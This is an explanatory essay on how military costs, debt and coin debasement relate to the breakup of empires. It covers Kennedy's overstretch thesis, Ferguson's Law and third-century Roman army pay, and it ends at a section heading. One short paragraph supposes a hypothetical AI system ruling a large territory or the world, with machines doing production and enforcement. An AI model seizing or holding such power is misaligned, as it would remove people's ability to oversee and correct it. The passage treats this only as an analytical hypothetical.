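# Fiscal overstretch, military costs and currency debasement in the breakup of empires

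## What can an empire do when it cannot pay its way?

A state is fiscally overstretched when it has taken on more commitments, most of them military, than it can pay for in the long run. Historians often count this among the reasons large empires broke up, and their most common examples are Rome and Spain. Roman emperors of the third century took almost all the silver out of their standard coins, and from about 260 the empire lost Gaul, Britain and Spain to a rival emperor. Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers on the agreed terms four times between 1557 and 1596, and in the seventeenth century his successors lost the northern Netherlands and Portugal. Both empires ran short of money and lost land within the same few generations, but judging how far the shortage caused the losses requires a little public finance.

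### The budget constraint

In any year, the money that comes into a treasury has to match the money that goes out:

R + B + S = M + C + D

- R is revenue: taxes, customs, tribute, and income from the ruler's own lands and monopolies.
- B is new borrowing.
- S is seigniorage, the issuer's gain from making money that costs less than its face value.
- M is military spending: pay, food, weapons, ships and fortresses.
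- C is all other spending apart from debt, such as the court, officials and public works.
- D is debt service, meaning interest and repayments on old loans.

The two sides of the equation always balance, because an unpaid bill is a loan to the treasury, willing or not, from whoever is owed the money. B therefore includes arrears to soldiers and suppliers, as well as spending from an old hoard. The equation cannot show whether a state is healthy, but it is useful for asking who paid for the state's spending.

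Hall and Sargent (2022), in *Three world wars*, applied a fuller version of it to the United States. They treated the Treasury and the central bank as one body and measured how far each source of funds rose above its peacetime level. From American entry in 1917 to the armistice, the First World War cost 37 percent of one year's GDP. Extra taxes covered 20.8 percent of that cost, interest-bearing debt 74.3 percent and new money 6.9 percent, with small offsetting items accounting for the excess over 100 percent. The Second World War, counted from December 1941, cost 118 percent of a year's GDP, and the shares were 30.2, 46.0 and 10.1 percent. Most of the remainder came from growth and inflation, which shrank the existing debt relative to the economy.

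The United States, a very rich state that won both wars, paid for less than a third of either with extra taxes. A wartime shortfall is ordinary and less serious than a fiscal squeeze, which is a lasting gap between what a state must spend to hold its territory and what it can raise. The United States avoided a squeeze because spending fell after each war while tax receipts stayed high, and for many years the government ran a primary surplus, meaning that revenue exceeded all spending other than debt service.

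### Ways out of a shortfall

A ruler whose military bill outruns revenue has seven options, and most rulers in trouble have used several at once.

The obvious response is to raise taxes. 't Hart, Brandon and Torres Sánchez's *Introduction* to a set of studies on eighteenth-century war finance describes early modern rulers as trying to maximise revenue while minimising political opposition, which varied a good deal with the tax. Excises, duties on goods such as beer, bread and salt, fell hardest on the poor, yet they provoked little opposition because buyers did not readily connect higher prices with government policy. Direct taxes on land and houses were riskier to increase because each owner could see what the state was demanding. States that relied mainly on land taxes did badly in long wars because they could never raise the rates enough to keep paying their troops. Taxes also take time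 to collect, so rulers who needed money for an army at once sold offices, crown lands and monopolies. These sales brought in cash but gave away future income and some control over the administration.

Borrowing is quicker, but it raises D in every later year, and the lenders may end up bearing the cost instead of future taxpayers. Hall and Sargent's *Financing Big US Federal Expenditures Surges* examines whether taxpayers, bondholders or holders of money paid for each American war. Bondholders bore a good part of the cost after both world wars. By 1920, rising prices and falling bond prices had cost them nearly half their real wealth. By 1951, a portfolio of Treasury bonds from the start of the Second World War was worth 70 percent of its original real value.

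Default cuts D immediately. It means any failure to pay a debt as contracted, including a suspension that ends in a negotiated settlement. Lenders lose money, as do their own creditors, and the next loan costs more or is refused. Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in *This Time is Different*, a survey of eight centuries of financial crises, found that inflation, banking crises and currency debasements often accompany default, so rulers who defaulted seldom avoided the other remedies.

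Debasement means lowering the precious metal in a coin while keeping its official value. The mint takes in old coins, strikes a larger number of poorer ones from the same silver and keeps part of the difference as seigniorage. According to *Money and Monetary Stability in Europe, 1300-1914* (Karaman, Pamuk and Yildirim-Karaman, 2018), dealers brought silver to such a mint because they left with more coins than they had brought and could spend them before prices caught up, which might take up to a few years. During England's Great Debasement of 1544 to 1551, the seigniorage rate rose from about 2 to about 20 percent, and seigniorage went from under 2 percent of the Crown's revenue in ordinary times to around a quarter. Later governments got the same effect from copper or paper money that they had stopped redeeming in silver or gold.

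It is not always clear who loses from debasement. *Good or Bad Money?* (Chilosi and Volckart 2010) uses wage records from late medieval towns and finds that real wages usually rose in the years of silver debasements. In Florence, nominal wages rose by almost 26 percent in 1347, and real wages that year were nearly twice those of 1344. This contradicts the usual view that debasement hurts everyone on a fixed money income, including wage earners, because prices rise before wages do. A few trading towns cannot represent every empire, but they are a reason not to assume that a ruler who debases the coinage cuts the real pay of everyone on the payroll. In principle, debasement also shrinks any debt fixed in the debased coin, which Karaman and colleagues list as a second kind of relief. But late medieval lenders had mostly protected themselves against this, since government debts were usually fixed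 in gold, which rulers were reluctant to debase, or in foreign money (Chilosi and Volckart 2010).

A government can also pay in kind, with grain, clothing, land, or the right to collect a district's taxes. This protects soldiers from bad coin and spares the treasury cash. Requisitions put the burden on farmers. Grain also spoils and is expensive to cart to a distant frontier. Soldiers who hold land or tax rights have an income that no longer depends on the ruler.

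An empire can leave its soldiers unpaid, which in effect forces armed men to lend it money. The soldiers suffer first, then nearby civilians, because hungry troops take what they need. Prolonged arrears tend to lead to desertion or mutiny.

The last option is to give up territory. Giving up a province narrows the deficit only if the province costs more to hold than it pays in taxes. This may be true of a poor frontier district full of garrisons, but it is unlikely to be true of a rich one in the interior. Withdrawal also harms the landowners and officials left behind, and people in other provinces may see it as a sign of weakness.

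### Six points at which a squeeze does harm

An empire can live with a shortfall for a long time. Whether the shortfall turns into something worse depends on six things.

1. The size of the military bill determines how much room there is for anything to go wrong. War was the main item of expenditure in the eleven European states that Karaman and colleagues followed from 1300 to 1914, and it regularly set off depreciations of their money. A state that already spends nearly everything on its army has little else to cut when a new enemy appears.

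2. The bargaining power of the people on the payroll decides whether a ruler can make them bear the loss. After an Ottoman debasement in 1444, protests won wage increases larger than the debasement itself. In 1589 Ottoman soldiers who refused to take "weak" coins revolted and killed the governor in charge of the monetary reform.

3. Trust in the money limits what debasement can yield, since the gain lasts only while people take the coin at its face value. Karaman and colleagues found that states of middling fiscal capacity depreciated their money most. Strong states did not need the revenue, and weak ones could not keep their own coins in circulation, because people turned to foreign coins or to silver by weight.

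4. The patience of lenders sets how long borrowing can stand in for taxes. A leading power may get more of it than its accounts deserve. *Exorbitant Privilege Gained and Lost* contains the estimate that Britain before 1914 gained about 1 percent a year on its government debt because investors accepted a lower yield on it than on comparable bonds. Lenders can also change how a state taxes. *Paying for War and Building States* compares eighteenth-century England and France, where government creditors belonged to the ruling coalition in both countries. England's creditors were also net lenders in the wider credit market and wanted prudence, and England transformed its public finances while France kept its old taxes.

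5. The consent of taxpayers puts a ceiling on R, and the ceiling can move. Violent clashes over taxation in Europe peaked in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and had subsided by the eighteenth, although tax burdens in several countries were still rising. One explanation, which 't Hart and colleagues take from the economists Peacock and Wiseman, is that people accept in a crisis taxes they would otherwise refuse, and go on accepting them afterwards. American experience fits: Hall and Sargent (2025), in *Fiscal Consequences of the US War on COVID*, found that earlier wartime surges left both spending and taxes permanently higher relative to GDP.

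6. The pace set by rivals determines much of M, whatever the ruler would prefer. China could keep its land tax low for centuries because its budget dwarfed those of its weaker neighbours, and its reserves usually covered its wars until the later eighteenth century. European states had neighbours of their own size. Their tax burden per head, measured in grain, doubled during the Wars of Religion and rose sharply again around the time of the Thirty Years' War.

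### What counts as a breakup

A breakup is the loss of large territories to separate rulers. Decline is a loss of wealth or power, and a declining empire may keep all its land for a long time. Motyl links the two in *Imperial Ends*, arguing that the structure of empires promotes decay and that decay makes it easier for them to lose territory piece by piece, though some empires, including the Soviet Union, collapsed suddenly. A change of dynasty replaces the rulers and can leave the territory whole. In a planned withdrawal, the ruler chooses to give up land, as the emperor Hadrian did in 117 with his predecessor's conquests in Mesopotamia. The distinction between withdrawal and breakup is not always clear. Portugal had granted its African colonies independence by 1975, but only after thirteen years of colonial war and a coup by its own officers.

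These distinctions matter because lists of fallen empires tend to ignore them. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) gives dates for more than 440 states over some 5,000 years and warns that an "end" may be a full collapse, a new form of government such as Rome's passage from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new Chinese dynasty on the throne. Kemp also describes Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires, in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. That would count against any theory in which burdens pile up over time, but historians rarely define a state's end, so the result provides little evidence about breakups in particular.

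### Shortage and breakup at the same date

Suppose an empire runs out of money and loses a third of its land in the same decade. The shortage may have caused the loss, because unpaid garrisons deserted or a province refused another tax. But war could just as well have caused both, since an invasion drives up military spending while it overruns provinces or leaves them to defend themselves.

The loss of territory may also have caused the shortage, because an empire that loses a province loses its taxes. Suppose an imaginary empire raises 100 and spends 100. Rebels then seize a province that paid 20 in taxes and cost 10 to garrison. Revenue falls to 80, ordinary spending falls to 90, and a campaign to recover the province adds 15, leaving the treasury 25 short. A historian with only that year's accounts would see a bankrupt empire breaking up, although its budget had balanced until the revolt.

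Karaman and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they asked whether war led states to depreciate their money, since states with bad money might also be more prone to start wars. In one set of tests, they therefore replaced each state's own wars with its neighbours' wars against third states. Those wars make the state more likely to end up fighting, but its own coinage is unlikely to have caused them. The link from war to depreciation held. This is good evidence that war empties treasuries, so there is reason for suspicion when an empire debases its coinage and breaks up during a war. The breakups of great empires are probably too few and too different from one another for the same method to work, so the evidence has to come from the order of events and from whether the soldiers, governors or taxpayers who broke away did so over money.

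How much a state's currency depreciates is only loosely related to how long the state survives. Between 1500 and 1914 the Ottoman currency lost value about 25,000-fold against silver and gold, yet the Ottoman Empire, though much reduced, still existed in 1914. The Dutch currency lost the least value, about 2.3-fold, but the Dutch Republic fell in 1795.

Some theories give money a smaller role. Structural-demographic theory, which began with Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions, treats a state's fiscal crisis as one of three interacting causes of instability, alongside falling living standards and competition among too many would-be members of the elite. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reviews the research that grew out of it. Lawson and Oak (2014) go further in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*. In their mathematical model, factions choose between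 accepting the political order and a costly rebellion, and the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful and most able to spend lavishly. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and tested the model only by varying its assumptions, so it shows only that this is possible. If they are right, heavy spending just before a collapse could reflect concentrated power rather than a shortage of money.

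An AI ruler here means a hypothetical AI system that governs a large territory or the whole world, with machines doing its production and enforcement. Such a ruler would change some of the six points at which a fiscal squeeze does harm, most obviously the bargaining power of soldiers who expect wages. It might leave others, such as the pace set by rivals, much as they are.

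## What does the imperial-overstretch thesis claim, and how well has it predicted?

Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, made the best-known argument that military costs bring down great powers. His book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) covers five centuries of rivalry between states and uses the term "imperial overstretch" for commitments that have outgrown a power's capacity to defend them all. Most of the debate concerned 38 pages about the United States near the end of the book. Kennedy added them at the publisher's request, according to *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (Porter, 2015). Congress then invited him to testify.

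### Kennedy's argument

Kennedy argued that economies grow unevenly because new technologies and trade routes favour different countries at different times, so no state keeps its economic lead for good. A country that pulls ahead can afford a larger army and navy. Over several decades, while its share of world output is near its peak, it acquires colonies, bases and allies and promises to defend them. Then its growth slows and newer competitors, some of which have spent little on war, begin to catch up. Once they can buy modern weapons, the older power has to spend more to protect the same places. *Understretch* (2001), by the historian Niall Ferguson, quotes passages in which Kennedy describes this extra spending as an instinctive response that makes matters worse, because the money comes partly out of investment. Less investment means slower growth, a smaller share of world output, and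 commitments that are even harder to defend.

Suppose a leading power produces 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while a rival produces 50 and grows by 4 percent. Each spends 5 percent of its output on its forces. After 36 years both produce about 200. The leading power spends twice as much on defence as before, but its military budget was once double its rival's, and the two budgets are now about equal. To restore its two-to-one advantage, it would have to spend 10 percent of its output. If the extra 5 percent came out of investment, its growth would probably fall below 2 percent and the rival would pull further ahead.

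Kennedy's claim is therefore about relative strength. Steven Hayward, reviewing the book for Reason in *Past Our Prime?*, summarized the American case as being that the United States was richer and better armed than forty years earlier, yet less powerful because others had gained more. Kennedy expected it to remain a very significant power among several, rather than shrink to the obscurity of Spain or the Netherlands or disintegrate like the Roman and Austro-Hungarian empires. He thought its leaders should try to make the erosion of its relative position slow and smooth. So even if Kennedy is right, the thesis explains only loss of rank. Explaining a breakup requires a further step, such as a rival that seizes provinces or subjects who see a chance to leave.

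Overstretch also differs from a fiscal squeeze, since a power can be overstretched while its accounts look healthy. In March 1989 Kennedy compared America with Edwardian Britain in The New York Review of Books and noted that the British budget had been in surplus except during the Boer War, while the national debt was falling. Britain's admirals worried that they might have to fight in too many seas at once. The government spent less than 10 percent of national output and could have raised more money, but its leaders doubted that voters would accept higher taxes.

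Parts of the argument are older than Kennedy's book. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described a "loss of strength gradient", in which a state's military power falls with distance from home because men and supplies cost more to move, so each additional frontier is more expensive to hold than the last. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that the cost of dominance tends to rise faster than the dominant state's ability to pay, because its allies leave it to bear the burden, its citizens consume more, and its technology spreads to rivals. Kennedy mainly added historical evidence. He found a strong correlation between the resources each side mobilised in the great coalition wars and which side won, though he allowed that geography, morale and individual folly also mattered.

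### The forecasts of 1987

Kennedy expected world production to keep shifting away from the Soviet Union, the United States and the European Economic Community and towards Japan and China.

Kennedy was right about the direction of Soviet power. He judged Soviet problems to be much worse than American ones, although he did not foresee how soon the state would collapse. It is less clear whether he had the right reason. Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, points out that Russia continued to decline after it gave up its empire and its war in Afghanistan. If military commitments had been the main trouble, shedding them should have helped. The objection has some force, but Russia was also dismantling a planned economy in the 1990s, and decades of bad investment would have taken more than ten years to undo.

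Kennedy's worst miss was Japan. In 1989 he estimated that Japan's output was about $3.25 trillion, compared with $4.8 trillion for the United States, and that it was growing 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points a year faster. At those rates, Japan would have overtaken the United States between about 2005 and 2016. Instead, its economy slumped from the early 1990s through the end of the decade, and by the mid-2020s it was about a seventh the size of America's. This counts against the theory as well as the forecast, because Japan had the light military burden that Kennedy considered an advantage.

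The thesis is harder to test on the United States, because it forecasts what happens if a country keeps overspending, and the United States cut its defence spending in the 1990s. Nau notes that the American economy grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1989, during the Reagan administration's military build-up, although Kennedy's argument suggests that arms spending was holding it back. Some of that growth was recovery from the severe recession of 1981 and 1982. Growth then averaged 3.6 percent from 1992 to 1999, while defence spending fell. Kennedy's defenders can cite this later period in his favour. *Understretch* observes that Western governments behaved as though they had taken his advice, and that American defence spending had fallen to 3.4 percent of GDP by 1997.

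America's overall position did not erode much either. At market exchange rates, it produced about a quarter of world output in the mid-2020s, roughly the same share as in 1990. But China's economy grew from well under a tenth the size of America's to around three-fifths over the same period. In 2001, Nau described China as slowing to 3 or 4 percent growth and facing potentially crippling problems. Kennedy declined his offer to reply, suggesting that another decade would give a fairer test. By the end of that decade, China's economy had overtaken Japan's.

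### Critics and defenders

Kennedy's early critics doubted predictions of American decline in general. Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, called that year's mood the fifth wave of American "declinism" since the 1950s. The economist and former presidential adviser Walt Rostow, in *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies*, objected that Kennedy was applying a British pattern to the American case. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye listed differences between the United States of the 1980s and the Britain of 1900. According to Porter, Nye and Huntington also argued that defence spending need not drain the economy and that America led willing allies instead of exploiting subjects.

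Kennedy replied in 1989 that no two great powers have ever been alike, and that many Edwardians had equally accurate reasons for resenting comparison with Spain. He argued that in each case the leading state faced a more competitive world than it had a few decades earlier. This is a fair answer to Nye, but it weakens the analogy, because that description fits every leading state whose rivals have started to catch up and does not show that military spending is to blame.

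The best defence of Kennedy's forecast for the United States also weakens his thesis. Kennedy noted that the Second World War had ruined the other industrial powers and left the United States with an artificially large lead. Law & Liberty's *America's Obvious Decline in Power* likewise argues that relative decline was close to certain when measured from the 1950s peak. Porter accepts this but still thinks Kennedy was right on the main point, because Kennedy advised gradual adjustment and never predicted collapse. But if the recovery of Europe and Asia was enough to cause America's relative decline, overstretch explains little of it.

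Other critics think Kennedy left out the most important causes. Hayward asked why, if defence drains the productive economy, Kennedy did not discuss welfare spending, which was far larger in every Western country. Porter's reading partly answers this, since he takes Kennedy to have described a three-way tension between defence, investment and consumption. Nau objected more fundamentally that Kennedy treated growth as something that happens to countries, and so could not see that domestic reform might revive one of them. Nau also thought Kennedy neglected legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of their government's right to use force. By Nau's account, the military balance between the superpowers changed little after 1970, but their citizens' willingness to defend the system did change. This matters for breakups because a well-armed empire can still lack people willing to fight for it.

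Ferguson argued in *Understretch* that the greater danger for the United States was spending too little. Its foreign policy had grown more ambitious under President Clinton while its armed forces shrank. He also questioned the assumption that expansion must cost more than it brings in. After the war of 1870–71, the new German state imposed an indemnity of 5 billion francs on France, about a quarter of French GDP and four times the previous year's Prussian defence budget. Such profits are rare, though. Even in 1943, when Germany extracted the equivalent of 16 percent of its own national product from occupied Europe, the proceeds fell well short of what the war cost.

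### Does military spending slow growth?

Economists can test Kennedy's claim that military spending slows growth more directly than the other links in his argument. There are good reasons to expect military spending either to slow growth or to speed it up. Armies take money, engineers and factories that civilian industry could have used, and the taxes and borrowing that pay for them can discourage private investment. But armies also protect property, train workers, put idle factories to use and pay for research.

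Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, disagree about the direction of the effect. Alptekin and Levine's *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (2012) combined 169 estimates from 32 studies and found a very small positive effect. Simpartl (2024), in a paper with the same main title, combined 405 estimates from 67 studies and found a small negative one. To compare studies that used different units, Simpartl converted each result into a partial correlation:

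r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the study had to estimate. The result lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely military spending and growth move together after the study allows for other influences. After correcting for journals' possible preference for striking results, Simpartl obtained averages between −0.107 and −0.052. Squaring these shows that military spending accounts for about 0.3 to 1.1 percent of the variation in growth that the other factors leave unexplained. Only one of Simpartl's methods gave a figure above 0.104 in size, his benchmark for an effect large enough to matter economically.

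Even this weak correlation may overstate the harm. Many of the studies measure military spending as a share of GDP, so a recession raises the measured military burden even if spending stays the same. On the other hand, the sample includes many poor and middling countries, while Kennedy was writing about leading powers that spend too much. Some studies in Simpartl's review find that military spending helps growth up to a point and harms it beyond that, which an average over all countries could hide. The averages also depend on the period studied. Estimates based on data from the 1990s are more negative, which Simpartl takes as a sign that disarmament after the Cold War helped growth, while studies covering longer periods tend to give more positive results.

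The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* examined defence build-ups in 164 countries since the Second World War. In a typical build-up, spending rose by 2.7 percentage points of GDP over two and a half years, and governments borrowed about two-thirds of the money. Each extra dollar of defence spending raised output by about a dollar, so the rest of the economy neither gained nor lost much at first. But public debt rose by about 7 percentage points of GDP within three years, and by about 14 in wartime, when social spending also fell. Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026), in *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices*, add that higher debt can crowd out private investment and cancel some of the early gain. This is close to Kennedy's mechanism, but the amounts are modest. At an interest rate of 3 or 4 percent, an extra 7 points of debt adds interest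 of 0.2 or 0.3 percent of GDP a year. It would take several build-ups, or a major war, to seriously strain a rich state's finances.

Over longer periods the effect may even be positive. In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) used 125 years of American data and a statistical model that allows effects to appear after long delays. They found that military spending has large and persistent effects on output because it shifts public money towards research and development. Innovation and private investment rise first, and productivity and GDP later. This finding runs against Kennedy's worry that America's military research was letting Germany and Japan get ahead in civilian technology. But they also found that public research raised output when it had no connection with war, while public consumption had only a modest effect. So a government that spent the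 same money on civilian research might do as well or better, and an empire that spends most of its military budget on pay and food should not expect much gain.

Ilzetzki (2025), in *Guns and Growth*, a review of research on military build-ups, also disputes the idea that higher military spending must mean fewer civilian goods. According to the Kiel Institute, which published the review, build-ups have not usually come entirely at the expense of private consumption, though growth can be lower or negative depending on how governments finance them.

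Together, these studies make it unlikely that military spending alone slows a large economy enough for it to lose its rank. Kennedy's argument does not require that effect, however. In the example of the two powers, the leader loses its military advantage to faster growth elsewhere before its defence budget harms its economy. The evidence does weaken the claim of a vicious circle, in which defending an empire makes the economy steadily less able to pay for it.

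### Ferguson's Law

Ferguson (2025), in *Ferguson's Law*, focuses instead on debt, arguing that a great power risks losing that status when it spends more on debt service than on defence. He traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, who warned that public borrowing lets ministers postpone ruin to a later age. A state crosses the "Ferguson limit" when D exceeds M in the budget constraint.

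The mechanism is that interest payments crowd out defence spending. A government has to pay interest on time or frighten its lenders, but it can cut the defence budget in any peacetime year, and voters usually mind that less than cuts to pensions or public services. As interest takes more of the revenue, the armed forces at first have fewer troops and less ammunition, and later fight with old equipment that nobody paid to replace. Rivals see that they would lose less and gain more by challenging the weakened power, which may then have to withdraw or fight at a disadvantage.

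How fast this happens depends on interest rates and growth. If d is public debt as a share of GDP, i the average interest rate on it, g the growth rate of GDP and s the primary surplus as a share of GDP, then next year's debt is:

d × (1 + i) / (1 + g) − s

If debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 4 percent and growth is 3 percent, debt rises by about one percentage point of GDP a year unless the government runs a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP. The interest bill is roughly the interest rate times the debt. A state can therefore cross the limit by borrowing more, paying a higher interest rate, or cutting its forces after a war.

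Ferguson chose cases that resembled the modern United States geopolitically, carried a heavy public debt for a long time and were exposed to the global financial markets of their day. These criteria are sensible for finding lessons for Washington but poorly suited to testing a law, because lightly indebted powers appear mainly as contrasts. His sample therefore cannot show whether such powers keep their rank longer than heavily indebted ones. The table lists his main cases and what happened to each power. It omits Habsburg Spain, which crossed the limit only briefly under Philip II.

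| Power | Position relative to the limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | Above it from 1714 to 1729 | Gradual retreat from great-power competition |
| Britain | Above it for most of the eighteenth century, on one set of figures | Lost the American colonies, but outlasted France as a rival |
| France | Above it by 1780 | Suspended debt payments in 1788; revolution in 1789 |
| Britain | Above it in 1857–61 and 1869–84 | The empire continued to grow |
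| Ottoman Empire | Above it in 1872, 1874 and 1875, and briefly later | Default in 1875; foreign creditors in charge of key revenues from 1881 |
| Austria-Hungary | Above it in all but eight years between 1867 and 1913 | Defeat and breakup in 1918 |
| Germany | Far below it from 1893 to 1913 | Defeat and revolution in 1918 |
| Russia | Back below it after the reforms of the 1890s | Revolution in 1917 |
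| Britain | Above it from 1920 to 1936 | Rearmed and won the Second World War |

The most instructive comparison is between eighteenth-century France and Britain. In 1780 debt service took 43 percent of French spending and the War Department 24.7 percent. In 1792 Britain spent 55 percent on debt service and 37 percent on the army and navy. Both states were over the limit because they spent more on debt service than on defence, but only France went through a revolution. Ferguson attributes the difference to Britain's lower interest rates, which averaged about 2.4 percentage points below France's between 1754 and 1789, and to British taxes not causing a crisis of legitimacy at home. Those two factors explain more here than the ratio of interest to defence spending does.

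Ferguson allows for exceptions. Crossing the limit for a few years need not be fatal, and Britain returned below it more than once, helped by budget surpluses in the nineteenth century and falling interest rates in the 1930s. A power that wins so completely that it can cut its forces to almost nothing may also cross the limit without excessive debt. A government can get back under the limit by defaulting, though borrowing will then cost it more. Ferguson also suggests that the Soviet Union may be only an apparent exception, because its planned economy hid its liabilities in the accounts of state firms. This last allowance is too generous, because very little could contradict the law if hidden debt can explain the fall of a power without much visible debt.

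### The American figures

Ferguson cites Congressional Budget Office figures for 2024 that put net interest at 3.1 percent of GDP and defence at 3.0 percent, though the same paper elsewhere gives 2.9 percent for defence. Interest averaged 1.8 percent and defence 6.4 percent between the Cuban missile crisis and the fall of the Berlin Wall. If defence keeps its recent share of discretionary spending, the budget office's projections imply that interest will rise to 4.9 percent of GDP and defence will fall to 2.5 percent by 2049.

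The United States crossed the limit in 2024 by so small a margin that the result depends on definitions. The White House budget office put defence at 3.2 percent of GDP that year and interest at 2.9 percent, which would leave the country under the limit. NATO's measure of American defence spending in 2023 was also 3.2 percent. But all the projections that Ferguson cites put interest well above defence spending by the 2030s, so the choice of measure affects when the United States crosses the limit more than whether it does.

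By April 2026 the US interest bill was on course to pass $1 trillion for the year, or about $88 billion a month (Pringle 2026, *When interest on national debt overtook military spending, it triggered a limit*). President Trump wanted to raise the defence budget by half, to $1.5 trillion. This would put defence spending back above interest, but only for a time, because forecasters expect interest to reach $2.1 trillion by 2036 (Ma 2026, *U.S. debt concerns weigh on Trump's plan to supersize the Pentagon's budget*). Even without the extra spending, publicly held debt should rise from about 100 to 120 percent of GDP over the same period.

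Trump's plan shows a weakness in the ratio, because the United States would probably comply with Ferguson's Law by going further into debt. The government had a deficit of $1.8 trillion in the last fiscal year, so it would probably borrow much of the extra $500 billion. Ferguson thinks that, without radical reform of pensions and health programmes, only a productivity miracle, possibly from AI, could bring the country back under the limit. Faster growth (g) would shrink the debt relative to the economy, provided that interest rates did not rise just as much.

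### What would count against the law

Ferguson says only that a power over the limit "risks" losing its rank, so no single case can refute him. His definition is also loose. He counts both interest and repayments of principal as debt service, but the American figures cover interest alone. The average American government bond matures in about six years, and the Treasury must repay and reborrow a large part of the debt every year. If repayments counted, the United States would have crossed the limit long before 2024.

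A proper test would first settle on a measure and define how many years over the limit count as a long time and what counts as a loss of rank. Researchers would then list every great power since 1500, including those with little debt, and compare how often powers above and below the limit declined over the following perhaps thirty years. It would weaken the case for the law if powers above the limit fared no worse than those below it, or if a simpler measure, such as military spending relative to the strongest rival, predicted decline better. The cases of Germany and Russia already suggest that staying below the limit offers little protection.

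The mechanism can be tested separately. If interest squeezes defence, military budgets should fall after interest bills rise, by more than the end of a war would explain. Britain after 1918 is a doubtful example because its military spending would have collapsed with the peace whatever it owed. Ferguson mentions in a footnote that interest also exceeded American defence spending in the 1920s, which is awkward for his law because the United States went on to become the strongest power in the world. But the ratio was high then mainly because the country had few commitments abroad and a small defence budget. Today it has global commitments and a much larger debt. If its interest bill exceeds its defence spending for the next twenty years and it still keeps its alliances and military lead, that will be much stronger evidence against the law than the 1920s are.

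## Why did Roman emperors take the silver out of their coins?

The army was by far a Roman emperor's largest expense. No imperial accounts survive, so historians estimate its cost by multiplying a number of soldiers by a rate of pay, then guess at the rest of the budget. Estimates of the army's strength run from 200,000 to a million men, though most for the second century lie between 300,000 and 400,000. Richard Duncan-Jones's *Money and Government in the Roman Empire* (1994) put the army at roughly three-quarters of imperial spending around AD 150, and a later estimate for the early third century is around 70 percent. Both are too uncertain for the difference between them to mean much. On either estimate, an emperor who closed the court, dismissed every official and stopped all building would have cut spending by no more than about 30 percent.

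### A soldier's pay

In the first century a legionary, or citizen infantryman, earned 225 denarii a year, paid in instalments of 75 in January, May and September. Speidel (2014), in *Roman army pay scales revisited*, considers this the only rate of pay that ancient writers record reliably. Domitian raised legionary pay by a third in 84, to 300 denarii, and it stayed there for more than a century.

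Historians reconstruct the later rates from scattered remarks. Septimius Severus, who won the throne in the civil wars of the 190s, raised soldiers' pay. No ancient writer says by how much, and modern guesses are usually 50 or 100 percent. The Greek historian Herodian writes that Severus's son Caracalla raised pay by a further 50 percent, and that Maximinus, an officer who took power in 235, doubled it.

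| Emperor | Denarii a year if Severus added a half | Denarii a year if Severus doubled pay |
|---|---|---|
| Domitian | 300 | 300 |
| Septimius Severus | 450 | 600 |
| Caracalla | 675 | 900 |
| Maximinus | 1,350 | 1,800 |

Some historians think Maximinus also added only a half, which would reduce the last row to about 1,010 and 1,350.

Around half the army served in auxiliary units, which recruited mostly non-citizens, and their pay is disputed too. Speidel estimates that auxiliary infantry earned five-sixths of the legionary rate, while Richard Alston argued in 1994 that all infantry earned the same. In reply, Speidel cites a speech from AD 128 in which the emperor Hadrian told troops in Africa that cavalrymen in mixed units earned less than those in all-cavalry regiments. The speech is good evidence that pay depended on a unit's status, but the dispute makes little difference to the total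 cost. At 300 denarii each, 400,000 men cost 120 million denarii a year. If half of them earned 250, the total was 110 million.

Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, put the annual cost of Caracalla's army pay rise at 70 million denarii. If a legionary's pay went from 450 to 675 denarii, that amount would have covered the rise for about 311,000 men. If it went from 600 to 900, it would have covered only about 233,000, which is too few for the period. Dio's figure therefore fits the lower rates better, although officers' pay and auxiliary rates complicate the calculation. It also implies a total pay bill of about 210 million denarii after the rise, which makes it hard to accept the 600 million given in MoneyMuseum's *The Fall of the Roman denarius*.

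Soldiers did not receive their full pay in cash, because the army charged them for food, clothing and equipment. *Another Day, Another Denarius* (Tripp, 2023) concludes that many had nothing left after these deductions. The treasury therefore needed fewer coins on payday than the pay rates suggest, although it still had to obtain the supplies.

### Gifts to the troops

A donative was a cash gift from an emperor to the troops, on top of regular pay. Emperors usually gave one on taking power and sometimes at other times, such as when they chose an heir. In the first two centuries the amounts had no fixed relation to pay, so the cost was hard to plan for.

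An emperor who owed his throne to soldiers could hardly refuse them money, because the men who had made him emperor could replace him. In 68 Galba refused to pay the donative that a supporter had promised in his name to the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops in Rome. The following January the guardsmen killed him and proclaimed Otho emperor. In 193 the Guard killed another emperor, Pertinax, and let two senators bid for the succession. Didius Julianus won by offering 25,000 sesterces (6,250 denarii) a man, and ruled for about two months before Severus marched on Rome with the army of the Danube.

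Macrinus, who took power after Caracalla's murder in 217, tried to save money more cautiously. He kept serving soldiers on Caracalla's pay rates and put new recruits on the lower rates of Severus. Dio lists this among the reasons for the revolt that overthrew him in 218. As the revolt spread, Macrinus promised his troops 5,000 denarii each, or five to eight years' pay. Giving that to 400,000 men would have cost 2 billion denarii, so he can only have meant the soldiers around him.

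Katsari counts 16 emperors between 217 and 268 in *The Concept of Inflation in the Roman Empire*, about one every three years, none of whom died a natural death. The troops expected money from each new emperor. An emperor might pay even if he knew the empire could not afford it, because a rival would offer the money if he did not.

### Few other ways to raise money

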